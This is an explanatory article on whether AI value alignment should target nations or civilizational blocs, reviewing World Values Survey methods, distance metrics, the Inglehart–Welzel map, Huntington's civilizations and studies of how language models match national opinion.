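# Nations and Civilizations as Units for AI Value Alignment

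## What it means to match an AI system to a population's values

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Much of it now deals with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large collections of text. But people's values differ on religion, family, authority, punishment and what the state owes to the poor, so a model that gives advice on a marriage or a dispute with a boss will come closer to some people's views than to others'.

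Studies have fairly consistently found that AI models lean towards Western culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) reviewed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024, almost all of which concluded that models favoured Western culture or the English language, or worked better for them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It compared 840 pieces of advice on personal dilemmas from three leading models with survey answers from ten countries. The advice was more individualistic than the survey answers, most of all for Nigeria. The one exception was Japan, where the models followed an older, more collectivist stereotype of the country.

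One proposed remedy is to pick a population and adjust the model until its answers resemble that population's answers. Judging a model by this resemblance is called population matching. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes it from other aims a developer might have when people disagree, such as setting out the range of views people hold on a question or following a particular perspective on request. The paper also points out that each of these aims is incomplete until somebody states whose preferences count. The usual choice is a country, and sometimes a bloc of countries that share a religious or historical heritage, such as "Confucian" or "African-Islamic".

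### The usual procedure

The work begins with a survey, most often the World Values Survey (WVS), a programme that has interviewed people in many countries about their social, political, moral and religious values in repeated rounds called waves. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Interviewers question individuals, but each sample is meant to represent the population of one country. Every answer is therefore labelled by country, while a small religious or ethnic minority may contribute only a few respondents.

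Some survey questions don't suit an AI system. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, kept 101 questions from the WVS. They dropped questions about a country's own political parties and about the respondent's neighbourhood, self-rated health or self-rated life satisfaction.

The researchers then sort the respondents into groups. Wedgwood and colleagues used thirteen combinations of language and country, such as Arabic speakers in Egypt and French speakers in Canada. In a 2024 study described in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), AlKhamissi and colleagues used finer groups, sorting the answers to 30 WVS questions by gender, education, social class and age.

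Each group's answers then need a summary, which can be the mean, the most frequent answer, or the full distribution (the share of the group that chose each option). Wedgwood and colleagues used the distribution, so a value of 0.62 for an option means that 62% of those who gave a substantive answer chose it.

Researchers then ask the model the same questions, and how they ask matters. They can leave the country out, tell the model that its user comes from Egypt, ask it to answer as an Egyptian would, or ask it to predict an Egyptian's answer. They can sample many answers and count them, read the probabilities the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to estimate the percentages itself. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these three measurements as interchangeable. Models also sometimes hedge or refuse. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers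 to between 79% and 86% of the questions, depending on the form of the prompt, so its scores cover only part of the questionnaire.

Last comes a distance between the two sets of answers. For options with no natural order a common choice is total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P(y) and Q(y) are the shares of the model's answers and of the group's answers that fall on option y. It is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For ordered options, such as a scale from 1 to 10, researchers often prefer Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the answers would have to move. Dividing it by the length of the scale again gives a number between 0 and 1. Some papers turn a distance into a mark out of 100. The score in *CAReDiO* (2025), for example, is 100 × (1 − d/d_max), where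 d is the ordinary straight-line distance between the model's list of answers and the culture's, and d_max is the largest distance possible.

A small distance between a model's answers and a population's is weaker evidence of shared values than it looks. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), none of three models came closest to the population most directly associated with its country of origin. Bielik-11B, trained in a Polish and Central European setting, came closest to Chinese respondents rather than to Slovak respondents, the available population nearest to its origin. The paper attributes this to the shape of the distributions, because some populations' answers happen to be spread out the way models' answers typically are.

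### A worked example

A WVS-style question asks whether divorce can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In two hypothetical countries, the mean answer is 5. Nearly everyone in country A answers close to the middle of the scale, while country B is split between people who answer low and people who answer high, with almost nobody in between. A developer who matches the mean would produce a model that always answers 5 for both countries.

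| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of 100 people | 25 answer 4, 50 answer 5, 25 answer 6 | 49 answer 1, 2 answer 5, 49 answer 9 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Gap between the model and the mean | 0 | 0 |
| People who give the model's answer | 50 | 2 |
| Average gap between a person and the model | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Total variation distance | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance, scaled to 0–1 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

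The model matches the mean answer in both countries exactly, but in country B it agrees with only two people in a hundred and is four points away from everyone else. The most frequent answer is no better a summary. If one person in B changes their answer from 9 to 1, the most frequent answer becomes 1, and a model that matches it will call divorce unjustifiable in every conversation, eight points away from the 48 people who still answer 9.

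Matching the whole distribution partly solves this problem. A model that answers 1 in 49% of conversations, 9 in another 49% and 5 in the remaining 2% has a distance of zero from country B, and its answers represent both camps. But a user who asks once gets only one answer. A random citizen of B and a random answer from this model would agree about 48% of the time and differ by 4.0 points on average, slightly more than if the model always answered 5. Matching the country's distribution therefore does little for the individual user. An answer that explained both positions might serve either camp better, but that is a different aim, which a distance between answer frequencies does not measure.

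A perfect national score can also conceal errors about the groups within a country. Wu and Bodhwani give the hypothetical example of two equally large groups answering a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% say yes and in the other 20%, which makes 50% overall. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still produces 50% overall, so its total variation distance from the population is 0, although its distance from each group is 0.6.

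Single questions also do not show how opinions are related. A model might reproduce a country's answers on divorce and on religion, yet pair them in combinations that hardly anyone there holds. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore includes the correlations between answers in its test, and the methods it examined for steering models towards demographic groups did not pass.

### Three choices inside the procedure

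The procedure produces a number that depends on decisions about how to group people, how to summarise a group, and whether the group is entitled to have its values matched. A reader of the results may never notice these decisions.

How researchers group people determines the unit, which is the entity whose values they measure and ask the model to match. Suppose the two camps in country B are its towns and its villages. If the researchers group the same hundred people by town and village, nearly all the disagreement lies between the groups. The target for a villager moves from 5 to about 1, although the villagers' views have not changed. Methodological nationalism is social scientists' term for the assumption that the nation-state is the natural way to group people.

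A group can be a unit for measuring values without being a bearer of values, meaning something that can properly be said to hold them. A person can hold the view that divorce is wrong. People born in March have an average view of divorce, but nobody would say that they hold it as a body, because the category only sorts people who hold their own views. A survey average cannot settle whether a nation or a civilization is more like the person or more like the people born in March, because any set of people has an average.

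Confusing the two levels leads to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about a person from a group average. Someone who concludes from B's mean of 5 that a citizen of B is probably a moderate on divorce will be wrong about 98 people in a hundred. The inference is also unreliable in less extreme cases. Suppose two countries average 6 and 5, and the answers in each form a rough bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country will give a higher answer than a randomly chosen person from the other only a little more than half the time. A chatbot that learns a user's nationality and adjusts its advice to the national mean makes this inference in every conversation. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), a review of 281 papers, advises developers to treat population-level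 frameworks of culture as hypotheses rather than fixed rules for individual users. The review also found that the papers often left the target population poorly defined.

Summaries of a population's values often discard more than they need to. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) examined 105 datasets for testing cultural alignment and classed 102 as majority-focused, meaning that they reward a model for reproducing the dominant pattern in a group. The paper notes that studies using the World Values Survey often keep only the most frequent answer, even though the survey records the full spread. A majority-focused test on food in Singapore could reward a model for knowing the Chinese majority's dishes without testing what it knows about Malay and Indian food traditions.

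Measurements do not directly bear on whether an AI system should match a population's values. One World Values Survey question asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Where most respondents agree, a model can reach a low distance from their answers only by agreeing about as often as they do. Forecasting public opinion requires this, but someone building an assistant for job applicants may have good reason to reject it. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to keep these purposes separate, because learning what people believe does not determine how a system should act on those beliefs. Wedgwood and colleagues score movement towards a country's answers but do not claim that such movement is always good. An argument for matching a nation's values needs another basis, such as a view about self-government or respect for a culture.

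### How common geographical units are

In a 2024 review of 90 papers, Adilazuarda and colleagues counted what researchers had used as a stand-in for culture. Region was used in 37 papers, language in 35 and both in 17. "Region" often meant a country, though a few studies used areas as large as the Middle East or as small as the area around Jakarta. None of the papers explicitly defined culture, so its meaning was implicit in their choice of dataset.

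Those figures describe practice up to 2024. A year later, Wu and colleagues found that 80 of their 105 datasets had labels for region, 61 for language, 13 for gender and 8 for religion. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers but contains no comparable count, so it cannot show whether the share of geographical units has risen or fallen. It does report that researchers still approximate culture through countries, languages and values surveys, and that a common shortcut is to describe a test's population by country or language labels alone.

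*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), another survey from the same year, reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed more than 375 papers and concluded that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies for culture than on established social science frameworks. Geography is still the most common basis for defining groups in research closer to population matching. Wu and Bodhwani, whose search ran to October 2026, identified 38 cases in which a paper paired a clear aim with a clear human reference group. The group was a country or region in 17 cases, a subgroup such as age or gender in 14, and an undivided population in 7.

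Criticism of grouping people by country or region has grown faster than the practice has changed. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), a study of what people in nine countries consider important in their own cultures, still groups its respondents by country and describes this as the norm in the field. Adilazuarda and colleagues had already called the usual contrast between one region and "the West" sociologically problematic, since the West contains as many cultural groups as anywhere else, but they defended it as a practical way to show that models represent non-Western practices poorly.

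## The case for the nation as the unit

AI researchers who sort people by country rarely explain the choice. There is a defence of it in cross-cultural psychology, where scholars have long debated whether nations have cultures at all. Countries are also practical units for surveying populations and regulating products, and some people see a political case for AI that reflects a nation's way of life.

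### Culture as a collective property

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist known for comparing national cultures, described culture as "the collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group from another. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* explains that the group may be an organisation or, for national culture, a nation. On this definition, one person's opinions are not a culture.

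In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the nation as a unit against critics who object that nations account for little of the variation in people's values and contain too much internal variety. They reply that culture is collective by definition, so a critic who points to differences between individuals is no longer talking about culture. They have a stake in the argument, since Welzel is a vice-president of the World Values Survey Association, for which he summarised it in *Nationology* (2021), and much of his research compares countries.

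The argument relies on averages because of the "miracle of aggregation". One person's answer about divorce may reflect the views they grew up with, but also a recent break-up in the family, a misread question or their mood that afternoon. Such incidental influences push some answers up and others down, so they largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people. On this view, the average then shows the central tendency of the nation's culture.

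Akaliyski and colleagues compare that tendency to a gravitational field, which draws people towards a common centre as they grow up. Other forces also influence people, but subcultures stay within a limited distance of the national culture. The likely channels are a national school curriculum, a single body of family and criminal law, an official language and national media. *Worldwide divergence of values* gives some support for the role of national media. It reports that people often prefer national and regional content even where foreign media circulate freely, and that there is no clear evidence that foreign media lead them to accept foreign values.

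When this picture was tested on WVS data, individuals' values clustered in concentric circles around their nation's centre. When answers were averaged by town or by region within a country, nations accounted for most of the variation among those averages. In a plot of various groups from five large countries, the groups from each country formed a distinct national cluster. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic categories explained a negligible amount of variation beyond what nations already explained. *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012) had similarly found that 299 regions in 28 countries sorted into homogeneous national clusters by cultural values.

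Part of the result for towns and regions arises because averaging removes most of the disagreement among individuals. In the earlier example of two countries whose answers average 6 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in each, country accounts for only about 4% of the variation among individuals. If each country were divided at random into towns of 100 people, the town averages would typically differ from the national average by only about a quarter of a point. Country would then account for about 80% of the variation among towns, even though no individual's answer had changed.

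But real towns are not random groups, and averaging does not remove differences shared by a whole town or region, so the test could have failed. If a country's devout south and secular north disagreed more with each other than with the neighbouring countries, their averages would not form a national cluster. Regional averages usually do cluster by nation, which is good evidence that nations have a common influence on the places inside them.

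The test cannot show that the variation it removes was noise. Two neighbours may disagree about divorce because one is devout and the other is not, and both may have held their views for decades. A sociologist describing the nation can reasonably average out their differences, but a chatbot has to answer one of them.

The finding about ethnicity and religion needs the same care, because the nation can account for more disagreement than other groupings do while most disagreement remains among individuals inside every group. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared people by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination, and found that countries were on average less similar to each other than the groups in the other categories were. Yet across all the categories, the median difference between any two groups was only a twentieth of the length of the scale. Survey researchers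 still dispute how much of the variation among individuals their country explains.

### Samples, laws and regulators

A developer who rejects the cultural argument may still choose countries for convenience. Most states count their residents in a census, so a survey organisation can compare its sample with the whole population and give extra weight to underrepresented groups. There is no comparable census of civilizations, online communities or political tendencies.

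The World Values Survey (WVS) collects data on people's values by country. Its seventh wave covered 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, and all its waves together have covered 120 countries and territories with over 90% of the world's population. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* credits the survey's popularity in AI research to its nationally representative samples, multiple-choice format and broad range of topics.

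A country also has institutions that can act on the results, including a legislature that can pass rules for AI systems, a regulator that can enforce them and courts that can hear complaints. A company that offers a chatbot in a country already has to follow that country's laws. The company also usually knows which country it is serving, but it would have to ask users about their religion or ethnicity, or guess.

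These advantages are weakest in some of the places where outsiders know least about public opinion. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) found that gaps in WVS data mainly affected politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Nine of the 40 countries studied lacked usable data for at least one component of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a widely used chart of countries' values. A national survey can therefore sample the population well and still lack data on the questions where a developer most needs guidance.

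### A nation's claim on its technology

The political argument concerns who should decide what values a model has. Countries already make collective decisions about school textbooks, broadcasting and advertising, partly to protect a shared public culture. A model built abroad can bring another society's assumptions into homework, office correspondence and personal advice without any such decision. A self-governing people may reasonably want a say in the model's values, even if its members disagree about what those values should be.

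Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, argues that no single conception of the good life could serve as the standard for all AI. He cites Arthur Mensch, a founder of the French AI company Mistral, who said that American models were "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways". Mensch has a commercial interest in that view because Mistral competes with American companies. He also proposed a European champion as the remedy, which suggests that the group with a claim on the technology could be larger than a nation.

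China has gone furthest among Gardels's examples. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, stated that AI-generated content "should embody core socialist values" and ruled out content that subverts state power, advocates the overthrow of the socialist system or undermines national unity. Other countries have worked on models of their own. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) mentions a Swedish version of GPT from the organisation AI Sweden and a Japanese counterpart to ChatGPT, which Japan's government began developing to address cultural and linguistic bias.

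None of these projects amounts to population matching. The Chinese rule specifies an official set of values, and a model that reproduced Chinese survey answers could break it wherever public opinion departs from the official line. State practice therefore supports treating the nation as a jurisdiction, an area where one authority sets the rules. It gives much less support to the idea that a model should copy the average citizen, and it doesn't settle whether a state may speak for its people on such matters.

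### How countries became the standard test

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) was one of the early large comparisons between a model and national populations. For it, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey (WVS).

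They put the questions to one of the company's own models and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then compared those probabilities with the share of respondents in each country who had chosen that option. The score for model m and country c was

S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ [1 − JS(P_m, P_c)],

where the sum runs over n questions, P_m and P_c are the two sets of shares, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance measures how far each set lies from the average of the two. It is 0 when they are identical and largest when they have no option in common, so a higher score means a closer match.

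When the researchers named no country, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model had learned mostly from English text, and North Americans had supplied most of the human feedback in its training. It could also be far more one-sided than any population. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the United States, 41% of people chose that answer, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

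The team then tried translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but this did not bring the model's answers closest to those of the people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a named country would respond worked better on average, but it also produced stereotypes. About 31% of Russians and a similar share of Americans told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, the model assigned a probability of 73.9% to that option and only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians had chosen. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

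Durmus and colleagues called it a simplifying assumption to treat each country as a whole, and wrote that it was "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinions". Their score reflects dissent because it uses the share of people who chose each option. But a developer cannot use it to decide how a model should behave towards a Russian in the 31% or the 42%, and the researchers declined to prescribe an answer.

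Tao and colleagues proposed the country prompt as a remedy. They used the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which cover topics such as trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality. One axis of the map runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, authority and the traditional family, to secular-rational values, which emphasize these less. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation.

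The updated version of their study covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories. The researchers asked each model the ten questions in up to ten wordings, placed the averaged answers on the map and measured the straight-line distance to each country. When the prompt named no country, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

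The researchers then instructed the models to answer as an average person born and living in each country. This brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o closer to the population's in 71% to 81% of the countries, depending on the model. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell to 0.36 units. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48. For these two countries, the model's default answers matched the population better than the answers it gave when instructed to imitate it.

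Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They also used software that repeatedly rewrites the instruction and keeps the wording that brings the model's answers closest to the survey. They then tested that wording on countries left out of the search, to check that it worked for more than the countries used to find it.

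| Model | Study | No country named | Country named | Automatically tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Tao and colleagues | 2.39 | 2.11 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Tao and colleagues | 3.35 | 2.83 | – |
| GPT-4 | Tao and colleagues | 2.69 | 1.65 | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | Tao and colleagues | 2.71 | 1.77 | – |
| GPT-4o | Tao and colleagues | 2.42 | 1.57 | – |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Eren and colleagues | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
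| Llama 4 | Eren and colleagues | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | Eren and colleagues | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | Eren and colleagues | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | Eren and colleagues | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The figures are average distances on the map, and the last column shows the tuning method that worked best overall. Naming the country reduced the distance for every model, and tuning reduced it further for four of the five open-weight models. The remaining distances are considerable. GPT-4o's 1.57 is roughly the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

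The positions are also not precise to two decimal places. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave the same ten questions to twelve models in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Every model that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell on the self-expression side, which supports the earlier finding of a Western lean. But changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, as much as the distance between some countries, while another model moved by only 0.11. Many of the twelve models were small, so the largest shifts may not occur in current systems. The study also tested default answers rather than answers for a named country.

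### What newer models do with a country's name

Daryani and colleagues have since tested four much newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked each model to estimate what share of a country's adults would choose each answer, and placed the results for 40 countries on their own version of the map. Distances on this version are numerically smaller than in the earlier studies, since the average country lies only 0.40 units from the centre.

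Without a country in the prompt, the models were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units from a country's latest position. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24. The average error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five least accurate results were for places in East and Southeast Asia. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) had already found a similar weakness with a different questionnaire. Naming a country brought seven of its eight models closer to the intended culture, but the models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

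There are also signs of national differences inside the models. *The Culture Within* (2026) calculated how far apart different countries were in three models' internal states. Across 903 pairs of countries, these distances had correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 with distances in the WVS, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. The models therefore hold some information about national values beyond countries' locations, though the paper limits its conclusion to this one measure of culture.

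The best evidence that a country is a workable unit for AI is that naming one in the prompt brings current models fairly close to its national average on questions that researchers have used for decades. This is not evidence that the nation is the right unit, because models might respond just as well to the name of a region or a religion, and researchers lack the survey averages to test that.

National averages also change over time, and the models track these changes poorly. Daryani and colleagues compared each model's picture of a country with earlier survey waves and found that the closest wave was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Ten countries had moved in a clear direction since about 1999, and the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the typical movement. Six others, including India, Japan and Indonesia, had reversed direction. Across these six countries, the four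 models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. Adding the year to the prompt barely changed how well the models matched the latest survey.

The effect of naming a country also depends on how the developer's prompt uses the name. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three prompts, measuring how far the models' answers were from the survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's default answers were about 0.34 from those of the target country. Telling the model that its user came from that country, the prompt closest to ordinary chatbot use, left the distance at 0.34. Asking it to answer as a national reduced the distance to 0.31, and asking it to predict a national's answer reduced it to 0.27. Across the four models tested, answers improved most on prominent subjects such as religion and gender roles, and less on trust in institutions and on democracy.

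Results are much weaker for everyday judgements. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people, many of them students, in 90 societies. Participants had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

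The models estimated differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33. They did fairly well on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. This may be because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so more of this information reaches the models.

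Eriksson and colleagues also tried prompts in the local language, which improved the estimates modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful comparison because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

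## The case for civilizational blocs

Algeria and Saudi Arabia differ in their everyday norms, but they share a language and a religion. Someone who thinks in terms of civilizations would expect them to resemble each other far more than either resembles Sweden, and might align an AI system to one set of values for both. The argument for such blocs began in the study of world politics. AI researchers have mostly adopted it through the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries into named cultural zones.

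### Huntington's thesis

When the Cold War ended, commentators disagreed about what would divide the world next. Samuel Huntington (1993), a political scientist at Harvard, predicted in *The Clash of Civilizations?* that it would be culture. He thought that states would remain the most powerful actors, but that their main conflicts would be between different civilizations.

Huntington defined a civilization as the broadest group with which people identify, short of humanity. A village in southern Italy and one in northern Italy have different cultures, but they share an Italian culture that sets them apart from German villages. Italians and Germans in turn share European features that Arabs and Chinese people lack. He thought no broader culture united Europeans with Arabs or Chinese people, so he called each group a civilization. Membership depends partly on objective features such as language,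 history, religion, customs and institutions, and partly on how people see themselves.

Samuel Huntington's list contained "seven or eight" civilizations: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and possibly African. By 1996 he preferred "Sinic" to "Confucian", because he wanted the term to cover Vietnam, Korea and Chinese communities abroad, and thought their common culture included more than Confucianism.

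Huntington argued that civilizations would outlast ideologies and matter more than states. Views about God, authority, the family and the individual had formed over much longer than the few centuries in which nation states had dominated world affairs. He thought cultural identity was harder to change than political belief, since a communist could become a democrat but a Russian could not become an Estonian. He also saw economic change weakening local and national identities, with religion taking their place. Non-Western elites were returning to their own traditions just as Western power reached its peak, and trade within regions was growing.

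Huntington also argued that contact between civilizations makes people more aware of their differences. He borrowed the political scientist Donald Horowitz's example of a man who is an Ibo in Lagos, a Nigerian in London and an African in New York. The example supports his point about contact, but it makes it harder to say which group's values the man holds. Huntington accepted that people redefine their identities and that civilizations overlap, although critics such as Amartya Sen and Edward Said thought he still portrayed civilizations as far too uniform and separate.

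For AI alignment, Huntington's prediction about conflict matters less than his assumption that people in the same civilization share basic values. Whether civilizations fight doesn't show whether their values differ, since they could agree about marriage and still fight over territory. Huntington's evidence was mainly wars, alliances and trade, so testing the assumption requires asking people about their values.

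### How Inglehart and Welzel built their map

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, political scientists who worked on the World Values Survey, wanted to know whether economic development changes values or cultural traditions persist. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they conclude that both happen and summarise the evidence in a map.

They averaged each country's answers to each of ten survey questions, then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many related answers. For example, in countries where people consider God very important, they also tend to reject abortion and express strong national pride, so one dimension can summarise all three. The analysis produced two dimensions. The loadings below measure how strongly each answer correlates with its dimension.

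| Answer | Loading, country averages | Loading, individuals |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional rather than secular-rational** | | |
| God is very important in my life | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| I am strongly proud of my nation | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| There should be more respect for authority | 0.73 | 0.51 |
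| **Survival rather than self-expression** | | |
| Economic and physical security come before self-expression and quality of life | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| I am not very happy | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| I have not signed a petition and would not | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| You have to be very careful about trusting people | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The two dimensions together account for 71% of the variation among country averages on these ten questions (46% and 25%). The same dimensions appeared when Inglehart and Welzel analysed individuals' answers, but they accounted for only 39% of the variation (26% and 13%). The map is therefore a good summary of how countries differ on these questions, but a much poorer summary of how individuals differ. Inglehart and Welzel attribute the weaker loadings among individuals to random measurement error, but averaging removes real disagreement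 within countries as well as error.

The map of the world's values uses ten questions. Inglehart had previously used 22, but that excluded any country missing even one of them. Scores from the ten questions correlate at 0.95 and 0.96 with scores from the 22, so shortening the list changed little.

Each country's scores on the two dimensions become its coordinates. AI researchers use a close variant of this procedure to place a model on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad, for example, took the 88 countries with complete data and converted each average answer into its distance from the mean country, in standard deviations. They then calculated two weighted sums of the ten answers, PC₁ and PC₂, and rescaled them to match the published map:

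x = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38
y = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01

The map's x-axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and its y-axis from traditional to secular-rational values. Researchers calculate a model's position from its answers in the same way as a country's. Cultural zones don't affect these positions because researchers add them to the map afterward.

### How the zones compare with Huntington's civilizations

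Inglehart and Welzel describe a country's position on the map as objective and the boundaries around groups of countries as "subjective". They report that a clustering algorithm gives roughly similar groups, but they drew the boundaries using Huntington's civilizations as a guide, so heritage partly determines which zone a country belongs to. Japan and East Germany, for instance, are close together on the map because both are secular, fairly rich and industrial, but they belong to different zones.

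The zones have changed since 2005. The 2023 map has eight groups, which *Cultural values and digital gap* uses to compare countries' online behaviour. The table shows the closest equivalents to Huntington's civilizations.

| Huntington's civilization (1993) | Closest zones on the 2005 map | Closest zones on the 2023 map |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, English-speaking | Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, English-speaking |
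| Slavic-Orthodox | Part of Ex-Communist | Orthodox Europe |
| Latin American | Latin America | Latin America |
| Confucian | Confucian | Confucian |
| Japanese | Confucian | Confucian |
| Islamic | No zone of that name | Mainly African-Islamic |
| Hindu | South Asia | West and South Asia |
| African (possibly) | Africa | African-Islamic |

Huntington's civilizations and the map's zones match most closely for Latin America and the Confucian countries. They differ on the West, which Huntington treated as one civilization and the map divides into three zones. The map also groups Japan with China, whereas Huntington separated them, and its 2023 version combines African and Islamic countries. The 2005 version's ex-communist zone had no equivalent on Huntington's list because its members shared a political history rather than a religion.

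Huntington also allowed a civilization's boundary to run through a country. His line between Western and Orthodox Europe cut across Ukraine, Belarus and Romania. A zone on the map contains only whole countries, because it is built from national averages. Replacing countries with zones therefore does not avoid methodological nationalism, since each country is still treated as a single unit.

Some countries could belong to more than one zone. Britain is close to both the other English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Spain and Portugal could join Latin America in a Hispanic zone, or all three could join the rest of Catholic Europe, Ireland and the Philippines in a Roman Catholic one. Inglehart and Welzel consider all of these options "both conceptually and empirically justifiable". That is reasonable for scholars exploring a dataset, but it is a problem for a developer choosing a target,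 because the average a model should match for a Spanish user would depend on the zone.

The evidence that heritage has some effect on values is stronger. Inglehart and Baker's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000) covers 65 societies and finds that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still affects values after economic development. Inglehart and Welzel report a correlation of −0.74 between communist heritage and self-expression values. They also found that each of eight zones had a significant effect on at least one dimension after they controlled for income per head and the types of work people do. But the English-speaking countries' high self-expression scores were no longer distinctive after they controlled for wealth and large service sectors.

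Religion within a country had a surprisingly small effect on values. Inglehart and Welzel found that German Catholics were much closer to German Protestants than to Catholics elsewhere, and Nigerian Muslims were closer to Nigerian Christians than to Indian Muslims. They expect that questions directly about religious identity would give a different result. They explain the pattern by arguing that churches shaped the values of whole societies in the past, and that national schools and media now pass those values on to everyone, including people who never attend a service. On this account, civilizational heritage explains why some nations resemble each other, but people acquire their values largely through their nation.

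### Why blocs might suit AI developers

The simplest advantage of blocs is that they allow larger samples per group. The latest map includes 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023). If a developer recruited 1,000 people to evaluate a model, an equal split would provide about nine people per country or 125 for each of the eight zones. Nine people cannot reliably represent a country, let alone its minorities. A larger group gives a more stable average, but that average is useful only if the countries in the zone have enough in common.

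Blocs could also fill gaps in the data. If a country has no recent survey, a developer might use answers from the rest of its zone. The map's history offers some support for this. When the 1995–97 surveys added six Latin American and two English-speaking countries, all eight fell inside the zones where the 1990 map would have placed them, so someone could have roughly predicted their positions from their heritage alone.

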